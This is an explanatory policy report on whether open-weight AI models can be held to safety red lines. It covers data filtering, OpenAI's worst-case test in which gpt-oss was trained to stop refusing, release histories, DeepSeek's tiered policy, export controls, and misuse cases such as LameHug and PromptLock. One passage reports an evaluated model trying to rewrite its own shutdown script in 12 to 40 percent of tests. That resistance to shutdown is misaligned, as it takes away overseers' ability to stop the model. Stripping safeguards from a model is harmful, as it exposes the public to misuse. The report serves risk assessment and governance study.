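Evo 2's developers trained the model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. They had the same aim as O'Brien and colleagues, but worked under less favourable conditions. A text model can learn a dangerous technique only if somebody has written it down, and good collections of such writing are rare, whereas genome sequences are standard scientific data available in public databases. A genome model may also learn general patterns from the permitted genomes that apply to the excluded ones.

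In 2025, Wei and colleagues quickly recovered some of the excluded knowledge through further training. Recovering the ability to model viral sequences is still far from being able to design a working virus, which is the ability a red line would depend on. But the result fits Casper and colleagues' conclusion from the wider evidence that filtering out an entire scientific domain can produce a durable safeguard, while filtering out a niche topic does not.

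### Testing the worst case before release

If a determined attacker can remove a model's safeguards, the developer can test the model with the safeguards already removed. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could train a gpt-oss model much further but could not build one like it from scratch. They took the role of this attacker and trained gpt-oss-120b using OpenAI's best internal methods.

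The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its general abilities. They then made two specialised versions, one for biology and one for hacking. The biology version learned to search the web while it worked, and was trained on expert questions and laboratory protocols containing planted mistakes. The hacking version was trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a program or file to find a hidden piece of text.

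Wallace and colleagues compared the results with OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had judged below its High threshold, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| Field | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on three | Generally the strongest, often by a small margin |
| Biology, tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with web search |
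| Hacking | Worse on every test that told the models apart | Not compared |

In the hardest hacking test, a set of simulated networks, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss succeeded without hints. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model might slightly increase biological risk but would not advance the frontier, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates the marginal risk, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same malicious training. The comparison with o3, which tests for the red line itself, is reliable only to the extent that the attack was strong. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they did not try putting back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers can also keep improving their methods for years after release,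 while the weights on people's disks stay the same.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured its model against a changing baseline, under its own rules and without outside oversight. They add that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing what their models could do with safeguards removed. Wallace and colleagues partly agree with the objection, warning that small increments can add up over a series of releases.

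The price of this test would be a problem if regulators made it compulsory. A million dollars is a small part of a frontier model's budget, but it is more than a fifth of the estimated $4.5 million for training a dense model with 30 billion parameters, and more than twice the $450,000 for the mixture-of-experts version. A regulator would probably have to pay for some of these tests itself or accept a cheaper standard attack that would miss more weaknesses.

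### Which red lines filtering could serve

Filtering suits precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why it worked for dangerous biology, while other researchers had little success filtering toxic language. A model can be rude or compliant without knowing any particular fact, so the behaviour is not confined to a small set of documents.

OpenAI's line for High biological capability, which concerns help for novices with known threats, is therefore the best candidate for data filtering, but the filter still has to be thorough. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. The two models had similar general abilities and similar biology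 scores. Halving the data still leaves plenty of examples to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document.

The Critical biological line is a worse fit because it includes helping an expert develop a new biological agent, and an expert can supply the specialist knowledge in the prompt. The model would contribute reasoning and general biology, which no developer of a useful scientific model would want to remove.

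Casper and colleagues treat hacking as an open question because attack and defence draw on so much of the same knowledge. The gpt-oss experiment suggests a more basic problem, which is that hacking also depends on general skills. Most of the hacking version's failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. A developer who fixes those faults to make a better programming assistant will also make a better hacker, and deleting hacking documents from the training data would not prevent this. GLM-5.3, for example, improved at hacking through post-training alone.

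A filter could still remove collections of known exploits and written guides to attacking particular systems. But an attacker can give the model the target's code and manuals, and supplying text to the model defeated O'Brien and colleagues' filter.

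## Case histories of release decisions

A hardware owner with enough skill can undo most safeguards built into a model's weights, so the decision to publish the weights is a single party's last chance to enforce a red line.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI made the first well-known decision of this kind in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a version with 124 million parameters that month, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. In the meantime, outside researchers tested how convincing people found the text, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

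GPT-2 could run on ordinary hardware, since the full model takes only 3 gigabytes at 16 bits. Others could also rebuild it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had made a copy, then decided against publishing it. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published theirs, which cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train. OpenAI withheld its own version for more than two months after that, although anyone could already get a similar model.

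GPT-2 was far below any current red line, so the lack of misuse is weak evidence of whether a staged release would contain a dangerous model. The stages did give OpenAI several chances to stop. Releasing the smallest versions first helps less when the concern is consumer hardware, because those are the versions that fit on a laptop.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were already sharing the files directly between their own computers. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran the smallest version on a MacBook, using 4-bit quantization to shrink it to about 3.5 gigabytes. A team at Stanford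 then spent less than $600 turning the same version into a passable assistant by fine-tuning it on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. In July, Meta released LLaMA's successor openly.

Sending weights to many trusted people is a weak form of restriction. If 1,000 researchers receive the weights and each has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping them private, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. A developer can avoid this risk by giving the researchers access through its own servers, so that they never hold the weights.

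Removing a model after publication doesn't work well. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator small enough for an ordinary gaming card. After its release, people discovered that it could generate child sexual abuse material. Its developer eventually took it down, but copies still circulate.

### The NTIA's advice to wait

In a 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, whether the government should restrict open weights. In July 2024, the NTIA advised against doing so for the time being. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, and also too little to rule them out for good. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against indicators of risk, and be ready to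 act, possibly by restricting some models.

The NTIA's advice to monitor models was reasonable for those of 2024, but it depends on finding evidence of danger before a dangerous model is released. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, the sort of monitoring the NTIA had in mind, came too late to affect that model's release.

If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, a government that sees a dangerous closed model has about that long to decide what to do about open ones. Mythos Preview gave the US government this kind of warning in April 2026. When an open-weight model with similar abilities arrived in August, the Trump administration still appeared to be considering how it might regulate open models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

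### Mythos Preview and the GLM models

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. On June 9, Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Because Anthropic held the only copies of the models, it could loosen its restrictions in steps and could have tightened them again.

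Z.ai made the opposite choice with GLM-5.2, whose weights it published on June 16. It was more careful with GLM-5.3 in August. Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained this model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting these flaws. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, under controlled conditions, while Z.ai tested it and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai also admitted that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

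The delay shows that a developer committed to open weights will hold them back for a while if it is worried enough. But Z.ai announced the length of the delay before it had finished the tests. To enforce a red line, a developer has to make the release depend on the test results and be prepared never to publish the weights.

Two weeks is also a short time for defenders. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the total are serious. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, nearly all the flaws that model had found were still unpatched. Anthropic's restriction gave defenders a little over four months before Z.ai published a model that was about as good at building exploits.

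### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) calls it China's first such policy written specifically for open-weight release. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but it will now approve open-weight releases separately from releases on its website and paid service, so a model can be approved for one and not the other.

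DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model available and the leading closed ones, and uses the result to place it in one of three tiers. It does this separately for hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because a model with mediocre average scores can still lead in one dangerous field. 程 (2026) sets out the conditions in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

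| Tier | How the model compares in that field | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Routine evaluation |
| L2 | At least level with the strongest open-weight model, but behind the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without the service's filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
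| L3 | At least level with the leading closed models | No release unless the red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin; the committee must also approve |

The five red lines across the four fields come from version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), each depends on where the model runs, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do. DeepSeek also commits to recording each release's marginal and cumulative contribution to a risk, which partly answers the objection that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

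A week before the policy came out, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned but could not veto. ChinaTechNews reports that in one test the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 percent of the time with the provider's filters on and 40 percent with them off. But switching off the filters is a weaker test than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, in which researchers also trained the model to stop refusing.

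The policy requires DeepSeek to prioritise safeguards that keep working after release, which favours filtering the training data. The policy also lists licence terms among its protections, but these will add little because DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict how people use a model.

DeepSeek's scheme would probably have put GLM-5.3 in L2, because it was the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out but was behind the best closed models on most tests. An evaluator who relied on CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, could have put it in L3. As long as open models trail closed ones by several months, few of them will reach L3, and the strictest condition will seldom apply.

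Small models are a bigger gap. A model that fits on a gaming graphics card will nearly always be weaker than the best open model of any size, so it will land in L1. Suppose a developer in 2027 compresses GLM-5.3's hacking ability into 30 billion parameters. Much larger open models will probably be stronger by then, so the small one will need no red-line analysis, even though it brings that ability to consumer hardware for the first time. The day after DeepSeek published its policy, TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) listed Alibaba's new open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, among other news. At 4 bits, its 35 billion parameters take up 17.5 gigabytes. Nothing suggests that this model is dangerous, but a tier based on ability alone doesn't account for how easily people can run it.

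DeepSeek could still block an L1 model, because its policy rules out any release whose remaining risk the company judges unacceptable, but it would make that judgement in private. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and outside experts join only when the company invites them. DeepSeek keeps the staff who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases, and it promises to state the reasons for each release in the model's documentation. But ChinaTechNews notes that the company has set no numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

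On December 4, Guancha (观察者网) noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. It isn't clear whether DeepSeek has withdrawn the policy or only taken down the file.

### What Beijing allows

Chinese developers have continued to release open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have been predicting since January 2025 that Beijing would force these developers to close their models. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which beat every rival on a leaderboard for web design code, and it uploaded the full weights on July 27, a day early. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

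Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, find that government support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models, but see no guarantee that the support will continue. They are also unsure whether developers can keep making money from models they give away, so some may close their models. The Jamestown Foundation expects Beijing to move towards a tiered approach, which would let it keep the benefits of open models while restricting the most dangerous ones.

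In addition to DeepSeek's policy, Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models before releasing the weights, according to 观察者网. If Beijing made such measures compulsory, it could do more to enforce red lines on open models than any American law, since many of the strongest open models come from China.

### Export controls

The US government has restricted models mainly through export controls, which Cremean (2026) describes as federal regulations on the movement of goods, services, technology and information across borders. These controls apply to information only while it is unpublished, so they work for blueprints and closed models but not for open weights.

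On January 13, 2025, the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights, requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, explains that the rule excluded published weights. The rule also excluded closed models weaker than the best published one, on the reasoning that there was no point in restricting them when a more capable model was free to download. A developer that couldn't legally send its weights to a company in China could, in principle, publish them online instead. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

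The next attempt covered access to a model as well as its files. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, concludes that the government has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order from the same month disclaims one.

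A government can therefore enforce an order on a closed model within hours. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 four days after the directive, and no comparable order from Washington or Beijing could have recalled them.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. The remaining chokepoints are the steps before publication and the services that people need afterwards. Some of these controls would work much better than others for a laptop-sized model.

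A government could require developers to get a licence before publishing a qualifying model. This would be the most direct way to enforce a red line, but it would bind only developers within that government's reach. An American rule, for example, would not stop the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot from publishing their models.

Access to closed models is another possible chokepoint, because developers elsewhere can use the outputs for distillation. Identity checks and limits on bulk use would slow distillation but would be less useful against small-scale copying, since Stanford's team needed only 52,000 examples to change how LLaMA behaved.

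Controls on AI chips can limit the size of the models a rival trains. They do much less about small models. An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A thousand of them could train the dense 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation in about six months:

(6.5 × 10^24) ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^10 seconds ÷ 1,000 ≈ 188 days

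One chip would need about 1.6 × 10^10 seconds, or five centuries, and a thousand chips would need about six months. The mixture-of-experts version would take the same thousand chips 19 days. Chip controls could still delay the large models that a developer might distil into small ones.

Governments can regulate the companies that host files or rent out computers, though these companies matter much less for a model small enough to run at home.

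An article on the legal site Just Security argues against export controls on open models because they would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse at home. It recommends judging models one by one. A second Just Security article says that controls can gain time and slow a rival, but are unlikely to decide who leads in AI when open releases and modified copies spread across every continent.

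### Clauses that relax a safeguard

Several developers have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without similar ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows this when the rival's system is high-risk, but OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar provision, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little risk of its own.

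Meta built the same idea into its thresholds in 2025. Under its framework, a model reaches the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta's model doesn't qualify if another available model already enables that scenario.

Under the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, a developer must protect the weights of a systemic-risk model against theft unless the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. The developer can also do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been fully assessed. METR's (2025) example framework, drawn mainly from the code, includes a section on such comparisons.

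These clauses make sense in terms of marginal risk, but they make each developer's restraint depend on the least careful developer. A single open release can lead several companies to lower their safeguards at once.

The theft exemption has the same gap as DeepSeek's first tier because it compares capabilities and ignores hardware. A company with a private 30-billion-parameter model slightly weaker than GLM-5.3 could leave the weights poorly protected because GLM-5.3 is already public. If a thief posted them online, anyone with a gaming card would have an ability that had previously needed 377 gigabytes of memory. At present, this would matter mainly for a small model that the Commission had designated as a systemic risk.

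### Ten developers, one release

GPT-2 became available when one of several people who could publish a copy did so. The same problem affects every red line that relies on developers' restraint. If n developers can each build a qualifying model, and each independently withholds it with probability p, then:

probability that all withhold = p^n

If ten developers each independently withhold with probability 0.9, the probability that all ten withhold is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Even though each developer is quite careful, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one publishes.

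| Chance that each developer withholds | 5 developers | 10 developers | 50 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | Under 0.01% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

The last column may be the most relevant to consumer hardware. Only a few companies can afford to train a model like GLM-5.3, but a model that fits on a gaming card costs $450,000 to $4.5 million to train at the prices used earlier. Far more than ten organisations can afford that, though most couldn't yet match the skill of the leading laboratories.

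The developer that publishes is likely to be the one that has most underestimated the danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. If ten developers each make an imperfect estimate of the harm from a release, and each publishes when its own estimate looks acceptable, the most optimistic developer decides the outcome for everyone.

Real developers don't decide independently, though, and this can change the result in either direction. They read the same test results and may answer to the same government. Suppose there is an even chance that a strict rule is in force. With the rule, each developer withholds with probability 0.99, and without it, 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that all ten withhold rises to about 51 percent:

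0.5 × 0.99^10 + 0.5 × 0.81^10 ≈ 0.51

A Chinese government rule could have this effect on all the Chinese developers at once. The reverse could happen if every developer relied on the same flawed test and published its model.

Competition has the opposite effect, because a company that publishes when everyone else withholds gets all the attention and users. In the extreme case, exactly one of the ten developers publishes each time, and each is equally likely to be that one. Every developer then withholds 90 percent of the time, but the chance that all ten withhold is zero. It is also zero if nine developers always withhold and the tenth never does.

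With an average of 0.9, the probability that all the developers withhold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, depending on how their decisions are linked. The figure of 0.35 is a starting point and covers only one generation of models. If the developers face the same independent choice again with the next generation, the chance that all of them withhold both times is about 12 percent. Relaxation clauses don't affect the chance of a first release, but they make a second and third release more likely.

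### The case for publishing

Restricting release can also hurt defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after its breach because the guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests for help, according to Axios. A request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out. A defender who runs a model locally doesn't have to get past a filter or send confidential data to another company during a crisis.

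Defenders can sometimes use a model without having its weights. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects with a GLM model for their maintainers, and Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing use Mythos Preview without holding a copy. Such hosted access gives defenders a head start that they wouldn't have if everyone got the model on the same day. But it helps only the defenders the developer selects, and a small hospital is less likely to be selected than a large software company.

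Researchers also benefit from open weights. Nearly all the work on tamper resistance used open-weight models, because outsiders can't retrain a closed one. Epoch AI didn't need Z.ai's permission to run its Firefox study of GLM-5.3. Much safety research could use models several months old with little loss, but a study of what the newest open model can do needs that model.

Open weights also protect customers against losing access. The June directive cut off every Fable 5 and Mythos 5 customer overnight, including those in countries friendly to the United States. Anyone running an open model at home or on a company server would have been unaffected. Open models are also cheaper, and they limit the prices that the few closed developers can charge.

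Those closed developers have a commercial interest in restrictions on their open rivals. Anthropic's staff wrote one of the main warnings about GLM-5.3, though Z.ai's own results supported it, and Ball was at OpenAI when he expressed surprise at Kimi K3's release. Open developers have commercial interests too. Publishing weights brings them users around the world, and a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model's abilities.

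Some supporters of restriction in the United States also argue that it keeps the country ahead, while opponents of regulation argue that any domestic limits would let China take the lead. A Lawfare essay rejects both claims. DeepSeek's policy and Z.ai's delay are some evidence against the opponents' claim, since Chinese developers have begun to restrict themselves without an American rule to copy.

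The decision to release is easy for most models that run on a laptop, because they are nowhere near a red line and publishing them has real benefits. With a qualifying model, the developer has to weigh benefits that hosted access could partly provide against the risk of a release it can't reverse. Waiting six months sets users back only six months if the danger turns out to be small, but if the developer publishes and the danger turns out to be large, copies stay in circulation for as long as people want to keep them.

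## Field observations of open models after release

After a developer publishes a model's weights, copies end up on public download sites, on the servers of companies that rent out access, and on private machines. Outsiders can see much of the activity on download sites, some of it at hosting companies, and very little of it on private machines.

### Download sites

Hugging Face, the largest site for open models, lets a developer "gate" a model, so that users must log in, share their contact details and accept the terms before downloading it. The developer can approve requests automatically or one by one. Gating creates a record of who downloaded the official copy. But anyone with access can re-upload the files without a gate, and people have done this with several of Meta's Llama models.

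In June 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter language model on posts from 4chan's politics board. Hugging Face disabled downloads within days, but copies survived elsewhere online.

Transformer uses the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a cautionary tale. The American company Runway published the model in October 2022. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the collection that the model's training images came from. It recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users soon put a mirror on the same site, under an account named after the model.

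The takedown mostly caused inconvenience. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's address stopped working until their maintainers pointed them to the mirror. Existing copies and the many modified versions were unaffected. The model has about a billion parameters and takes up only 2 gigabytes at 16 bits.

A takedown is more likely to work if it happens quickly. Suppose each person who downloads a banned model has a 0.5 percent chance of uploading it again. If the site removes the model after 100 downloads, the chance that at least one person uploads it again is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 percent. After 1,000 downloads, it is more than 99 percent. A popular model can pass 1,000 downloads within hours, long before anyone outside the developer has finished testing it.

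In 2025, the researcher Bahrad Sokhansanj identified 8,608 repositories of language models with altered safeguards. In a test, 20 such models complied with 80 percent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19 percent for unmodified models. More than half of the repositories used a file format designed for consumer hardware. The busiest 5 percent of uploaders accounted for over 60 percent of downloads, so a hosting site could disrupt most current downloads by acting against relatively few accounts, at least until other people uploaded the same files.

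In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found almost 35,000 downloadable add-ons that let image models generate fake pictures of particular people, nearly all of them women. Users had downloaded these add-ons about 15 million times, mostly from the site Civitai. In May 2025, Civitai banned add-ons for depicting real people, under pressure from payment companies. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned add-ons on Hugging Face.

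Download sites could still delay the spread of a model that crosses a red line if they acted quickly and together. They may not want to. Hugging Face, for example, would have to remove models that it considers useful for defence. Its *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving both the same class of tools.

### Companies that run open models

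Most people who want to use a model as large as GLM-5.3 have to rent access to it. The hosting company has the same controls over its customers as the developer of a closed model. But a customer banned by one host can go to another, because no host controls every legitimate route to the model, as a closed model's developer does.

How much protection a host adds depends on the model. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the safety organisation SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish that benchmark. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 without a filter therefore offers almost no protection. It could add a filter such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French developer Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language.

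In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported that someone had emailed malware known as LameHug to Ukrainian government bodies. Once on a computer, the malware sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands that the model returned. These commands collected information about the computer and copied documents. The instructions went through Hugging Face's servers, so the company was in a position to see the attack. The Ukrainian team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence.

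Hugging Face could cut off the accounts involved, but researchers later found 284 different access keys in samples of the malware, so blocking a few would not have disabled it. The attackers also didn't need a hosting service, because they could have run a model of this size on their own gaming graphics card and had the malware contact that machine.

### Scans for private machines

Outsiders can find a privately run model only if its owner has connected it to the public internet. In January 2026, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reported the largest search for such models. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet. They looked for computers running Ollama, a free program many people use to run language models at home.

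Over 293 days, researchers found 175,108 machines in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a little over 30 percent were in China. Most of the machines appeared only intermittently. Researchers saw 36 percent of them just once, while about 23,000 accounted for roughly three-quarters of all observations. If the count relied on internet addresses, it probably included some home computers several times, because many providers change their customers' addresses.

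It is unclear how many of the machines were in private homes. Fixed telecom networks, which include home internet providers, accounted for 56 percent of the machines. Under a different classification, telecom and residential networks made up 32 percent, the same share as the largest cloud companies. SentinelLABS could not classify 16 to 19 percent, depending on the method.

The machines mostly ran small models. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, on 26 percent of machines, and 72 percent of the quantizations were in 4-bit formats. At 4 bits, a model of that size takes up 4 to 7 gigabytes, which a good laptop can handle. The three most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which were well behind the frontier by the end of 2025. The scan shows widespread use of open models on modest hardware, but no evidence that anyone was running a qualifying model.

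By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. The scan missed machines that kept this default, were behind a firewall or had no internet connection, as well as people who use other programs. Nobody knows what share of users expose their machines. If it is one in 10, the total would be about 1.75 million, and if it is one in 100, about 17.5 million.

The sample is also skewed towards careless owners and people who deliberately share a server. A criminal who wants privacy has good reason to keep the default setting. SentinelLABS found at least 201 machines, about 0.1 percent of the total, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. That number doesn't measure criminal use, because many people want an uncensored model for lawful reasons, and somebody who has downloaded weights with the refusals removed doesn't need such instructions.

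An exposed Ollama server lists its models by name, so investigators could search for a particular model, but the owner can hide it from that search by renaming the file. Even if a scan found a dangerous model, it might not lead to action. A cloud company can switch off a customer's machine, but SentinelLABS notes that security teams often have no legal or contractual power over a machine in a home.

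Criminals can also use the exposed machines for free. On almost half of them, the model could use tools to run code or operate other software. In January 2026, the company Pillar Security described a group that searched for unprotected model servers, checked that they worked and resold access to them. Pillar's decoy servers recorded about 35,000 attack sessions. An attacker who uses someone else's home computer can run an open model without owning the hardware, and any investigation leads first to the victim's address.

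### Crimes and demonstrations

Reports of malicious AI often mix real attacks with research prototypes. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program, which had no known victims, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through Ollama to write scripts that searched, copied and encrypted a computer's files. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype, which they had uploaded to a malware-scanning site during testing.

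PromptLock showed that a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card could write the working parts of a ransomware attack. The model doesn't have to run on the victim's computer, since the malware can connect to the attacker's server. But the ransomware was ordinary, and a competent programmer could have written the scripts in advance. It was far from crossing a red line for autonomous attacks on hardened systems.

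In 2023, a seller on a hacking forum offered subscriptions to WormGPT, which he said he had built on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open-weight model from 2021. It did not refuse requests for phishing emails or malware. Press coverage ended the business within weeks, but there is little evidence of how much damage its customers did.

The clearest cases of crime committed with models on an offender's own computer involve images. In May 2024, US prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. Investigators found the images on his laptop. Instagram had reported his account after he sent images to a teenage boy, so his detection depended on him sharing the images rather than on any monitoring of the model.

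| Case | Type | Model | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLock, 2025 | University prototype | gpt-oss-20b | Local server |
| Epoch AI's Firefox study, 2026 | Research demonstration | GLM-5.3 | Rented or laboratory hardware |
| LameHug, 2025 | Attack on Ukrainian government bodies | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Hugging Face's servers |
| WormGPT, 2023 | Criminal service | GPT-J, according to the seller | Seller's servers |
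| Resale of exposed servers, 2026 | Theft of access | Various | Victims' machines |
| Anderegg, 2024 | Alleged production of abuse images | Stable Diffusion | His own computer |

None of these cases involved both a qualifying model and the offender's own hardware. In December 2025, Transformer likewise wrote that there were few known concrete cases of DeepSeek's models causing serious harm, although some cyberattacks had been reported.

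The scarcity of documented cases is weaker reassurance than it sounds. Investigators can't tell from a phishing email which model wrote it, and police who recover malware may never see the computer it was written on. LameHug became a documented AI case because it contacted a model during the attack. An attacker who uses a model only to write the malware leaves no such trace.

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The IWF (2026) used the figures to call for EU action. The figures cover images that people published and don't show how many came from open models or private machines. Some of the rise could also reflect better detection.

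### Making it a crime to hold a model

Most laws against misuse apply to what a person does with a model, but Britain has passed one that applies to merely possessing one. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images or helping to create them. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so a file of weights counts as one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

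Before the Crime and Policing Act 2026, British law already banned making or possessing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but not the models that offenders had fine-tuned to produce them. The government's factsheet on the Act says that offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

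The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the model for. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce illegal images, but having an ordinary copy isn't a crime under this section. According to the factsheet, the offence will not criminalise AI developers. People accused of possession have a defence if they prove that they didn't know what they had and had no cause to suspect it. They also have a defence if they received the file unasked and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.

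Hosting companies are not liable if they didn't know what a user had uploaded and removed it promptly once they found out. This gives download sites a strong reason to act on reports but doesn't require them to inspect every file. The offence also applies to British citizens and companies acting abroad.

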